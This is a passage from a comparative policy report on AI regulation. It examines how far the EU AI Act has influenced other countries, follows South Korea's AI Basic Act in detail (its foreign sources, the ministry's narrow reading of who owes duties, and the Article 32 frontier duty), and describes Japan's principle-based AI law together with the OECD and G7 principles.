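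Crum questions whether the AI Act is comparable to the GDPR. Europe's privacy rules dealt with fairly well-understood harms and built on older law, whereas nobody yet knows all the harms AI will cause. Companies may also want AI regulation more than they wanted privacy rules, because they cannot win the public's trust on their own. Much of the internet ended up controlled by a few large companies, but the AI market may not. (This point seems weaker for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build.) The Act also leaves much of its detail to later standards and guidance. Crum therefore expects the EU to borrow from other governments as well as influence them.

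The most negative assessment came in 2025 from Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), who found that few countries had copied the Act. Peru had passed laws that echoed it, and Bologa found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. CEPA's explanations include that the Act is complex, that it came before international talks on AI had produced much agreement, and that companies face compliance costs before a product earns anything. Later that year, *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also judged the Brussels effect weaker for AI than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

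### Which countries have copied it

Canada's bill had already failed. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its own law. The bill would have set rules for "high-impact" systems and tied the largest fines to a company's worldwide revenue. But AIDA was part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law, and the whole bill lapsed when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session in January 2025.

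Brazil's bill, which dates from 2023, has got further. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and Almada notes that it tries to strengthen the European model's protection of fundamental rights. The Senate approved it in December 2024. According to CEPA, industry had by then weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and the lower house ended 2025 without passing the bill.

Chile is Greenleaf's example of a legislature emulating the Act. Its government proposed a bill in May 2024 that would ban AI systems of unacceptable risk and regulate high-risk ones. The lower house passed the bill in 2025, leaving the Senate to decide. Colombia's government sent a risk-based bill to congress in July 2025.

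Peru acted earlier than any of them, passing its first AI law in July 2023, before the EU had settled its final text. That law was short and mainly promoted the technology. A regulation of September 2025 added detail, forbidding some uses and setting duties for high-risk ones. CEPA also counted seventeen further bills, but reported analysts' warnings that Peru lacked the oversight to enforce what it had passed.

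Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law has three risk tiers and requires labels on some AI-generated content. Unusually, it requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. Vietnam has therefore copied more of the EU Act's product-safety method than most countries that talk about risk tiers.

Switzerland decided in February 2025 against a general AI statute. It plans to join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights and democracy, and to amend its existing laws sector by sector. CEPA reports that Swiss officials want to stay compatible with the EU to protect exporters, but are wary of adding European-style requirements at home. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself. As a member of the European Economic Area, it takes on most of the EU's single-market law, so its adoption of the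 Act is weak evidence of the Act's appeal to countries with a free choice.

The EU AI Act may also have spread to Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring and housing. Almada notes that American lawyers describe the law as influenced by the EU. The state later postponed the law's start date.

The table shows where the main parts of the Act have reappeared.

| Part of the AI Act | Similar provisions elsewhere |
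|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Laws in Peru and Vietnam; bills in Brazil, Chile and Colombia; a single "high-impact" class in South Korea |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Laws in South Korea, Vietnam and China |
| Local representatives for foreign companies | South Korea; Vietnam for some high-risk systems |
| Bans on particular uses | Peru's regulation; bills in Brazil and Chile |
| Conformity assessment before use or sale | Vietnam; certification is only voluntary in South Korea |
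| Fines tied to turnover | Brazil's bill and Canada's lapsed one; South Korea's fines stop at ₩30 million (about €21,000) |

The first three are easy for a government to adopt. A risk tier is a definition, a labelling rule takes a few lines, and a local representative gives the ministry a contact. Conformity assessment needs technical standards, testing bodies and trained officials. Bans and large fines need less administration but provoke more opposition from companies. They appear more often in bills than in laws, and may be dropped before a bill passes.

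Risk tiers alone are also weak evidence that a country borrowed from the EU AI Act. Regulators were sorting activities by danger long before the Act, and two countries can both classify hiring software as high-risk while imposing quite different requirements on the companies that sell it.

#### China's labels

The EU probably had little influence on China's labelling rules. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes to carry a visible label and another hidden in the file's metadata, according to *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation report on corporate AI policies. The equivalent EU duties took effect only in August 2026.

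Chinese officials could have read the EU's proposal, which was published in 2021, so the order of events does not settle whether it influenced China's rules. But China already had separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, the last of which took effect in August 2023. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that Chinese regulators were moving ahead of the EU in some of these areas. The aims also differ, since China's rules on algorithms and synthetic media require companies to control content and follow values the state defines.

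In 2018, before the EU regulated chatbots, California passed a law requiring some bots to identify themselves, so Siegmann and Anderljung suggested calling the spread of such duties a "California Effect".

#### Other models

Some governments have instead followed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, a non-binding document that 193 countries have endorsed. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation report, Nigeria's AI strategy of September 2025 explicitly drew on it, and the strategies of Kenya, Ghana and Mauritius followed it too. UNESCO is the Foundation's partner in the project, so the report may overstate UNESCO's influence. Still, a non-binding text is attractive to a government that wants to show it has an AI policy before it has a regulator.

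The legal record so far gives little support to Almada and Radu's worry that countries copying the Act will inherit its weakness on fundamental rights. Few countries have copied enough of it for that to happen, and Brazil's drafters tried to correct the weakness. A country that adopts the Act's risk categories without its checks has a more immediate problem, because nobody is examining the systems it has labelled high-risk.

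### What company disclosures show

The strongest claims for the Act's influence on companies come from one dataset, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari's July 2026 article for the broadcaster Euronews, reported that nearly half of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures had no legal obligation to follow it. This finding came from the Foundation's analysis of the dataset, which is also the source of *Responsible AI in Practice*.

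The Foundation selected almost 3,000 companies, favouring large ones and those in industries where AI might affect many workers. It used a language model to search their annual reports, policies and websites, and to fill in a standard questionnaire wherever there was explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. (The report also gives this figure as 28.7%, but its breakdown by industry fits 13%.) Of the companies that did, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of those had their headquarters outside the EU. By these percentages, about 96 non-EU companies cited the Act, or roughly 3% of the sample.

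The analysis does not support the claim that these 96 companies had no legal obligation to comply. The Foundation classified companies by headquarters, but the Act's coverage does not depend on where a company is based. American firms made up 35% of the non-EU group, and Hajdari reports that technology and healthcare companies with a large European business drove North America's share. Many of these companies are probably subject to the Act. If an American company follows the Act only for its European customers, that is not de facto adoption, because the law already requires it.

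A citation shows that the company considered the Act worth naming to investors or customers, which is some influence. Companies cited the other named frameworks much less often. Among companies that followed a framework, 12% cited the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and 10% cited international technical standards.

But a citation does not show which of the Act's rules a company follows, or in which countries. A bank could mention the Act because its lawyers are preparing for it, without having changed any software. The Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems did not yet apply when the companies wrote these documents. Only 12.4% of companies in the full sample reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems. A Brussels Times opinion article on the same analysis, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, welcomes the figures but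 says the real test is whether people can find out when AI is being used and challenge harmful results. It also notes that American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by making Europe-only versions of their products.

To measure de facto adoption, researchers would have to compare what the same company sells in different places. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung works, has made a similar comparison of release dates. It examined 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that at least 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Companies therefore sometimes treat the EU as a separate market.

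*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) attributes most of the delays caused by regulation to the GDPR. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though it says that enforcing the Act might. Release dates also don't show whether the Act's safeguards have spread, because a model can be released in Paris and Chicago on the same day with European safeguards in both cities, one or neither.

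### Design or politics?

The Act's supporters can reasonably blame some of its slow spread on politics. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, scrapped his predecessor's AI safety policy and soon signalled that the United States would resist foreign digital rules it considered unfair. In February, the United States and the UK declined to sign the statement on AI from an international summit in Paris, although China and every EU member signed it. Crum notes that even this statement, which raised many of the same concerns as the Act, did not name the Act as a major inspiration.

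Worries about competitiveness are another reason for governments not to copy the Act. The Commission estimated that the original proposal would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. A government trying to build up its own AI industry may not want to impose such costs while that industry is still small. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), ITIF's affiliate, urges countries in the Global South to reject European-style AI rules wholesale and write more flexible ones with their neighbours.

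In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, accompanied proposed cuts to the GDPR. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The reasons were also political. Crum reports that the Commission had already been considering a pause under pressure from Washington and from European companies and politicians.

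By early July 2026 the Council and the Parliament had both approved the proposal's main change, a postponement of the high-risk deadlines, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's bulletin *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026). *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) puts the main delay at sixteen months, which moves the rules on uses such as hiring to December 2027. The rules on AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. The rest of the Act has largely kept to its schedule. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence*.

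American pressure cannot explain most of the foreign decisions, because several came before Trump took office. South Korea's parliament passed its lighter law in December 2024, and Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before the inauguration, more because of Canadian politics than American pressure. The UK and Japan had preferred lighter rules for years.

The Act's design seems to explain more. Japan and South Korea both tightened their privacy rules to win free data flows from the EU. The EU offered neither country a comparable reward for AI rules, and both chose much lighter laws than the EU's. The comparison is imperfect because both governments want to promote their AI industries and may have resisted strict rules even for a reward. But a legislature seems to have little reason to take on the cost of conformity assessments at home when its exporters have to go through the EU's anyway.

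It is also too early to compare the Act with the GDPR, because other countries had been copying EU data protection law for two decades when the GDPR took effect. The Omnibus delays the evidence further, so governments that want to know whether conformity assessment makes hiring software fairer will have no European results to study until at least 2028. Lawmakers in Brazil or Chile who vote before then will have to decide whether to adopt the EU's model before the EU has tried it.

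## What did South Korea copy, and what happened to it?

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, a step that Brazil and Chile are still considering. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before the EU had applied any of its own high-risk rules. It is a framework law, which sets aims, institutions and broad duties and leaves the detail to later rules. The Ministry of Science and ICT supplied that detail in an enforcement decree and guidelines, and changed much of what the legislators had borrowed.

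*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park 2026), an article in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, gives the fullest account of how this happened. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021, sits on the presidential council for AI strategy, and led the drafting of a proposal that became the prototype for the council's plan to amend the Act. The ministry helped fund the research, which sharply criticizes the ministry. Readers can check Park's interpretation of the Act against its text, but the account of officials' motives comes from someone whose advice they rejected.

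### Where the parts came from

Park traces the main regulatory provisions to several foreign sources.

| Part of the Korean Act | Foreign source | What Korea changed |
|---|---|---|
| One law for AI in every industry | EU AI Act | No banned uses, far smaller fines, one broad category of regulated company |
| The term "high-impact AI" | Canada's lapsed AI and Data Act | It replaced "high-risk AI" in the Korean bills during 2024 |
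| A safety duty above a compute threshold (Article 32) | Partly California's SB 1047, along with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations | No outside audits |
| Guidelines on high-impact AI | EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework | The duties mostly protect "users" |

High-impact AI means a system that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and is used in one of the areas the Act lists. The list resembles the EU's and includes medical devices, transport, hiring, loans, public services and school assessment. The government can add areas by decree (CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). A company that provides such a system must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

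SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors every year. Article 32 of South Korea's law requires neither. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations are non-binding statements from the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit, which gave its government another reason to address frontier models in its own law.

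Korean legislators borrowed rules that no government had yet put into practice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 three months before the Korean vote, Canada's bill lapsed eleven days after the vote, and no company had yet had to follow the EU's high-risk rules. The legislators could study how other governments had drafted and debated these texts, but not how the rules worked. In Shipan and Volden's terms, this was closer to imitation than to learning.

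### Who in Seoul wanted what

The ministry wanted a law quickly. Its AI policy division descends from a telecommunications regulator that had already extended its authority from phone networks to internet services and digital platforms. Park argues that a single law for all industries appealed to the ministry because such a law strengthened its claim to AI over rival ministries. The ministry also had a less self-interested reason to hurry, since Korean media and voters tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law is in place to punish anyone.

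Park reports that officials mainly wanted the law to provide a legal basis for promoting the industry. They hinted in private that they had to include regulation to win over activist groups and progressive legislators. The ministry's early drafts contained a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civil society groups attacked it, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023, and the dispute helped keep the bill from passing before the Assembly's term ended in 2024. The next Assembly removed the principle.

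The most active of these groups included the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted a law modeled on the EU's, with bans on the most dangerous uses. The Korean law adopted the European structure but included no bans.

Legislators wanted to pass an AI law early. The committee responsible for AI also oversees broadcasting, one of the most bitterly contested subjects in Korean politics, and parties choose its members with broadcasting in mind. In 2024, eleven of the twenty members were former journalists and only three had a background in science or technology. The final text combined nineteen AI bills. When it reached the judiciary committee that December, the chairman proposed passing it with the "passenger doors open" and fixing any gaps afterwards.

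Siegmann and Anderljung expected European AI rules to spread most easily to countries without large AI companies of their own. South Korea is a harder case because its technology companies stood to lose from such rules. Naver handled about 63% of Korean web searches in 2025, against 30% for Google. Naver and Kakao, another platform company, liked the Act's support for industry but worried about the rest. American companies lobbied too. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for clearer definitions and no compulsory outside certification. Park says Seoul weighed these requests carefully, partly because of its alliance with Washington and the risk of a trade dispute.

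So the Act gave nearly everyone something. It contains more provisions promoting AI than regulating it, and the regulatory provisions were loose enough that each side could hope the decree would favor it.

### How the ministry narrowed the Act

By early 2025, the US government had turned hostile to the EU's approach, Canada's bill had died, and Korean lawyers had begun to find drafting errors in the new Act. A legislator proposed delaying enforcement for three years, but the committee did not support it. The ministry chose to narrow the Act through the decree and guidelines instead of amending it, and about 80 outside experts helped prepare them. It issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

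The guidelines narrowed the Act's main category, high-impact AI, so much that it is now close to empty. Hiring software qualifies only if it is fully automated, so a program that ranks candidates for a human recruiter usually will not. The ministry said that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars. The decree exempts even those cars from some or all of the operators' duties if they comply with transport law, and it treats digital medical products and nuclear power plants similarly.

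A larger change concerned which companies the duties bind, and for whose benefit. Hiring is the clearest example.

### One hiring decision under two laws

In Park's example, a developer builds hiring software and a startup resells it unchanged. An employer buys it and uses it to decide on a job applicant. Suppose the decision is fully automated, so the Korean duties apply.

| Who | Under the EU AI Act | Under the Korean Act, as the ministry reads it |
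|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with the heaviest duties | Operator, with duties |
| Startup that resells the software | Distributor, with light duties such as checking for the CE mark | Operator, with duties |
| Employer | Deployer, with duties of its own | User, whom the operators must protect |
| Job applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, with almost no protection |

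The employer's position explains the difference. The EU AI Act gives each company in the chain its own role, but the Korean statute puts them all into one category, the "AI business operator", which has two branches. One covers companies that develop and provide AI, and the other covers companies that provide products or services "by use of" a developer's AI. Many Korean lawyers took the second branch to mean businesses such as the employer. An analysis from the Taiwanese university NYCU likewise lists the distinction between developers and deployers among the features that the Korean Act shares with the EU and Canadian texts.

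The ministry based its reading on the word "provide". An employer that screens applicants does not provide AI, so on this reading it is not an operator. It receives AI from the startup, which makes it a user, and the Act's duties mostly protect users. The developer and the startup therefore have to protect the employer. The applicant, who may miss out on a job because of the software, appears only in the article on impact assessments. Operators need only "endeavour" to carry these out, and the article carries no penalty.

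Some of the results are odd. The Act requires notice to the user that a product runs on high-impact AI, and the decree allows that notice to appear in the contract. The startup can comply by telling the employer that the hiring software uses AI, which the employer already knew when it bought the software. Under the guidelines, the startup should also monitor a hiring process it will never see. And it is supposed to assess effects on applicants it has never met, for the benefit of a customer that may be far larger.

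Park blames the ministry's past as a telecommunications regulator. Phone companies have power over their subscribers, including business subscribers, so telecoms law protects the user. A software startup seldom has such power over an employer. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Assembly wrote "users" into the statute before the ministry interpreted it.

The guidelines do recommend considering affected people, such as the applicant, in some cases, though Park finds no clear basis for this in the statute. The decree also requires markings on AI-generated images and sound that leave the service that made them, which helps people who come across them later. Courts don't have to follow the ministry's guidelines. Park thinks the more natural reading of "by use of" covers employers, and if a court agreed, employers would have duties that the ministry had told them they did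 not have.

The problem extends beyond hiring. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Because the bank sells loans rather than AI, it could argue that it is neither kind of operator and need not tell applicants that AI is judging them. According to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, a ZDNet Korea report by 김 (2026), Kang said the wording leaves room for this argument but did not claim that the bank is exempt. Applicants who don't know that AI was involved would find it harder to challenge the result.

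Kahn-Freund noticed that borrowed words can change their meaning in a new country. The duties in South Korea's Act look familiar, such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging oversight. But the company with the most control over how the software treats an applicant no longer owes that applicant any duty under the Act.

### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 is South Korea's rule for frontier models, and it is short. A developer whose system passes the compute threshold has to:

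1. Identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life.
2. Set up a risk management system that watches for safety accidents and responds to them.
3. Submit the results of both to the minister.

The statute leaves the threshold to the decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP. The decree also requires that the system use state-of-the-art technology and that its risks could broadly and seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A system must meet all three conditions, and the last two are matters of judgement. A developer above the threshold could therefore still argue that its model has fallen behind the state of the art, or that its risks are too narrow to count.

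The duty also applies to foreign developers. A foreign company has to appoint a local representative if, for example, it has at least a million users in South Korea or an annual turnover of at least ₩1 trillion.

The maximum fine under the Act is ₩30 million (about $20,000), a trivial sum for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. If a developer breaches Article 32, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can fine it only if it disobeys. Suspending a popular chatbot would cost its owner much more than the fine, so the Act's force depends on whether the ministry would ever issue such an order.

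It has little reason to do so yet. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so companies will face them in January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the ministry will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

### Robust, or only untested?

Park observes that the ministry reshaped the broad duties on high-impact AI but left the frontier duty mostly as the legislators had intended. This could mean that Article 32 is robustly drafted. It applies to a small group of companies, gives them duties that many of them already accept, and doesn't depend on the confusing distinction between operators and users.

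According to Park, the ministry had little to fix in Article 32 because it affected so few companies, none of them Korean. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that two American models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, had passed it. By contrast, the rules on high-impact AI threatened to burden Korean hospitals, banks and carmakers, whose complaints gave the ministry a reason to narrow those rules.

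"Mostly as intended" is also a little generous. The two extra tests are not in the statute, which mentions only compute, and they can only reduce the number of systems that the article covers. Park is also unhappy with the guideline that explains the duty, calling its requirements rigorous at one point and "broad and ambiguous" at another. Developers and officials can tolerate ambiguity for a while if nobody has to settle what the words mean.

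The best evidence would be a report filed under Article 32. None seems to have become public in the Act's first ten months, but some may exist, since developers must send these reports to the minister and the article does not require anyone to publish them.

The visible cooperation has taken another form. In June 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute on the safety of advanced models, according to the Electronic Times article *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화* (박, 2026). Officials may learn more about a model from such an agreement than from a filing. But OpenAI signed it by choice, so we learn little from it about whether the ministry could obtain the same information from a developer that refused.

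Article 32 is untested for now, but South Korea's own industry may provide a test. The government is paying for computing power and data for a group of Korean teams building large models, and it plans to narrow the field through competitive reviews until 2027. The law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that all four remaining teams had models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in August 2026. Being on that list does not mean that a model has crossed the threshold. If one does cross it, the ministry will have to enforce Article 32 against a company the government has supported, and Korean industry will have a reason to ask for changes.

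### The ministry and its critics

The ministry argues that South Korea is still catching up in AI and cannot regulate like a leader. In September 2026 the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports that Bae considered slowing down a very different matter for a country that is behind than for one that leads, but accepted that AI needs brakes that work. The narrow definitions and the grace period fit this policy. A ministry can also change a decree faster than the Assembly can change a law, which is useful when the technology moves quickly.

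This defence justifies a lighter law, but it does not explain why such a law should protect the employer from the startup. The ministry could have excluded most hiring software, as it did, and still required the employer to answer to the applicant in the remaining cases.

Civil society groups think too little is left. When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would damage competitiveness (Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*). The National Human Rights Commission opposed any delay in enforcement and asked for a stronger decree. In January 2026, Minbyun and its allies said the Act ignored citizens' safety and human rights.

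Businesses object more to the uncertainty. CCIA (2025), an American technology lobby, wanted the decree to separate developers' duties from those of companies that build AI into their own services, and to define "user" as the person who finally receives the product. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticised broad definitions and blunt regulatory triggers. In October 2026, nine months after the Act took effect, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for 19 changes. It complained that AI for internal use faces the same rules as services for customers, according to 박's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) in the Busan Ilbo. But the ministry's guidelines appear to exclude companies that only use AI internally, and a few weeks later Kang, a specialist lawyer, worried that a bank might escape the Act that way.

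Both sets of critics have a point. The Act may do little for the job applicant and still require a small reseller to write a risk management plan and an oversight plan, and to keep records, for a customer that did not ask for them.

The choice of regulator also matters. The EU's adequacy talks had pushed Seoul to make its data protection commission independent, but no foreign government checked who would enforce the AI law. The Assembly gave that task to a ministry whose main job is to promote the technology. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the problem of keeping the ministry's rules aligned with the commission's.

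### Repairs since January 2026

The presidential council on AI strategy, which the Act gave a statutory basis, was among the first to call for changes to it. In item 34 of its February 2026 action plan, the council says that the regulatory provisions lack clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with international practice. It tells the ministry to change the protected person from the "user" to the "affected person" and to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. These changes would bring the Korean Act's structure closer to the EU's by restoring distinctions that it had dropped. The council also wants to reduce the burdens on developers, including by explicitly exempting general-purpose models from the high-impact category. Park helped shape this plan and so is not a neutral judge of it.

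The amendments that have passed do not settle who must protect the job applicant. One, which the Assembly approved in December 2025, encourages public bodies to buy AI products and provides for groups that have trouble using AI. The draft decree under it added jobseekers and farmers to those groups, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Another, passed in October 2026, requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data through a central hub, according to 이's report for the news agency Newspim, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

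Legislators have plenty of other ideas. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, by the count of 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, an article for the news site iNews24. All nine were still pending in early August. The bills pull in different directions:

- Kim Sung-won's would let the state designate and manage models that pose a grave risk to national security or public safety.
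- Kim Hyun's would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.
- Jeon Jong-deok's would extend the high-impact category from hiring to the way employers assign work and manage staff.
- Kim Woo-young's would remove the labelling duty where AI has only helped with simple edits, such as correcting colours.
- Ahn Cheol-soo's would have developers add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, and service companies add marks that people can see or hear.

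Ahn's bill would bring back part of the EU's division of roles, but only for labels. Kim Sung-won's bill would change the frontier rules most, because officials could designate a dangerous model by judging its risks directly. Kim's bill comes from the conservative opposition, which suggests that support for stricter frontier rules extends beyond the groups that wanted an EU-style law.

On 6 November 2026 the council tried to make AI lawmaking more orderly, after legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. It decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report on the meeting. The main exception is defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover. The council also decided that the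 government should clarify companies' existing duties and avoid adding new ones, but should legislate quickly if misuse of AI threatens life, safety or basic rights and existing law is inadequate.

The council's decision guides ministries but does not bind the Assembly. Park cites an OECD finding that the executive formally initiates only about 6% of South Korea's primary laws, although ministries often draft bills for friendly legislators to introduce.

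The preference for clarifying duties may also be hard to apply to the Act's most obvious fault. If the Assembly makes employers answerable to job applicants, Park could fairly say that this clarifies what a law modelled on the EU's was always meant to do. Employers would see it as a new duty, because the ministry has so far told them that they are users with no duties.

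## What do principle-based laws such as Japan's require?

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, five months after South Korea's, requires much less of companies. It is principle-based, meaning that it states aims and sets out how the government should pursue them, while companies get non-binding guidelines. It contains no risk tiers, banned uses, compute threshold or fines, although the government was drafting penalties eighteen months after the law passed.

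Japan had considered a tougher law. In early 2024 the government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. Jiji Press (2024) reports in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* that by December 2024 an expert panel was advising the government to legislate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily. The panel also wanted a law that would let officials ask companies, including foreign ones, for information when something went seriously wrong.

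Japan passed its AI law in large part for economic reasons. It ranked twelfth in the world for private investment in AI, and in a 2024 white paper the government set out to make it the "most AI-friendly country", according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy for the prime minister, said a new law was needed because Japan lagged behind in AI and many citizens were worried about the technology.

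### What the Act contains

The Act has 28 articles, and One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter on Japan's AI law (2026) finds that in effect only Article 7 addresses companies. Most of the others assign work to the government.

Most of the principles in Article 3 concern growth. They say Japan should keep its ability to develop AI, make its industry more competitive, support the technology from basic research to everyday use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. One paragraph deals with harm. It warns that using AI for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways may make crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement easier, and it calls for transparency and "other necessary measures". It does not specify who must be transparent or to whom.

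Article 7 of Japan's Act covers anyone who develops or sells AI products or uses AI in business. The South Korean employer and bank that may fall outside South Korea's law would therefore count as regulated companies in Japan, though their duties would be slight. A company should "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments adopt. FPF describes the second duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate", but the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), uses that softer wording only for research institutes and citizens. The difference matters little in practice because the Act sets no penalty for refusing to cooperate.

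Under Article 16 of Japan's AI Act, officials collect information on how people develop and use AI, analyse cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and then give guidance or advice. If a company's chatbot revealed patients' medical records, for example, officials could ask the company what happened and advise it to fix the fault. If the company refused to answer, the Act would give them no power to search its offices, demand its records or suspend the chatbot, although they may have such powers under privacy law.

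FPF's *Comparative table* of the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws lists one sanction for Japan, "name and shame". The entry is based on Japanese press reports that the government would probably be able to name offending companies in serious cases. No article of the Japanese law mentions this sanction, though the phrase "other necessary measures" in Article 16 may allow it.

Under Articles 18 to 28 of Japan's law, the prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters whose members are all the other cabinet ministers, including those responsible for consumers, health and policing. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet approves and the prime minister publishes. South Korea instead put a single ministry in charge of its law, and that ministry also has an industry to promote.

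Sources disagree on whether the Act covers foreign companies. FPF's table lists it as having no extraterritorial reach, while Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, reports an official clarification that it should apply to foreign companies too. Because nobody could be punished under the Act, the question hardly mattered until the government began to consider penalties, when it became central.

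Two short provisions of the Act have mattered more than its principles. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow "the purport of the international norms", so principles agreed abroad have a regular way into Japanese policy. A supplementary article requires the government to review the Act as international trends and social conditions change, and to act on the findings.

### Where the international norms came from

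Some of these norms began in Japan. In April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and now prime minister, hosted a meeting of G7 ministers and proposed common principles for developing AI. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and several countries outside the organisation signed up to them. They hold that AI should:

- benefit people and the planet
- respect human rights, fairness and the rule of law
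- be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results
- be robust, secure and safe
- have someone accountable for how it works.

A month later, the G20 met in Osaka and endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. That brought in governments that had not signed the original, including China's.

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process as G7 chair in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made generative AI a concern for heads of government. In October 2023 the G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI. Under the code, developers should make AI "robust, secure and safe" by testing for risks before release, watching for misuse and incidents afterwards, sharing information about incidents, publishing their models' abilities and limits, and protecting the models from theft. They should also disclose their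 risk management policies and work on ways to mark AI-generated content.

The wording therefore became more specific as it moved from the OECD to the G7, and its target narrowed from everyone involved in AI to a small group of developers. Neither text is legally binding.

FPF finds the same core ideas, including transparency, accountability and safety, in the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws, and concludes that the laws share aims but differ in how they pursue them. Their vocabulary also differs. The OECD's definition of an AI system inspired the one in the EU AI Act, but Japan wrote a different definition for its own law, even though it had done much to promote the OECD's principles.

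### What companies have reported

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. A company fills in a questionnaire on how it identifies risks, tests and secures its models, handles incidents and marks AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. In April 2025 it published the first round of answers, from twenty organisations including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu.

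The OECD analysed these twenty reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) and found that many organisations combined several testing methods, including attempts to make their own systems misbehave. It also found that the large technology companies had the most developed practices. Few organisations apart from some large companies used technical tools, such as watermarks, to show where content came from.

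These findings show what companies were willing to put in writing, in a common format that lets readers compare them. They are weak evidence that the code changed anything. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with poor practices can stay out. Companies that take part describe their own practices and face no audit, and the largest developers were already publishing much of this material. The watermarking result is perhaps the most informative, because the code asks for watermarking and most participants still had little to report.

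### What Japan did under its Act

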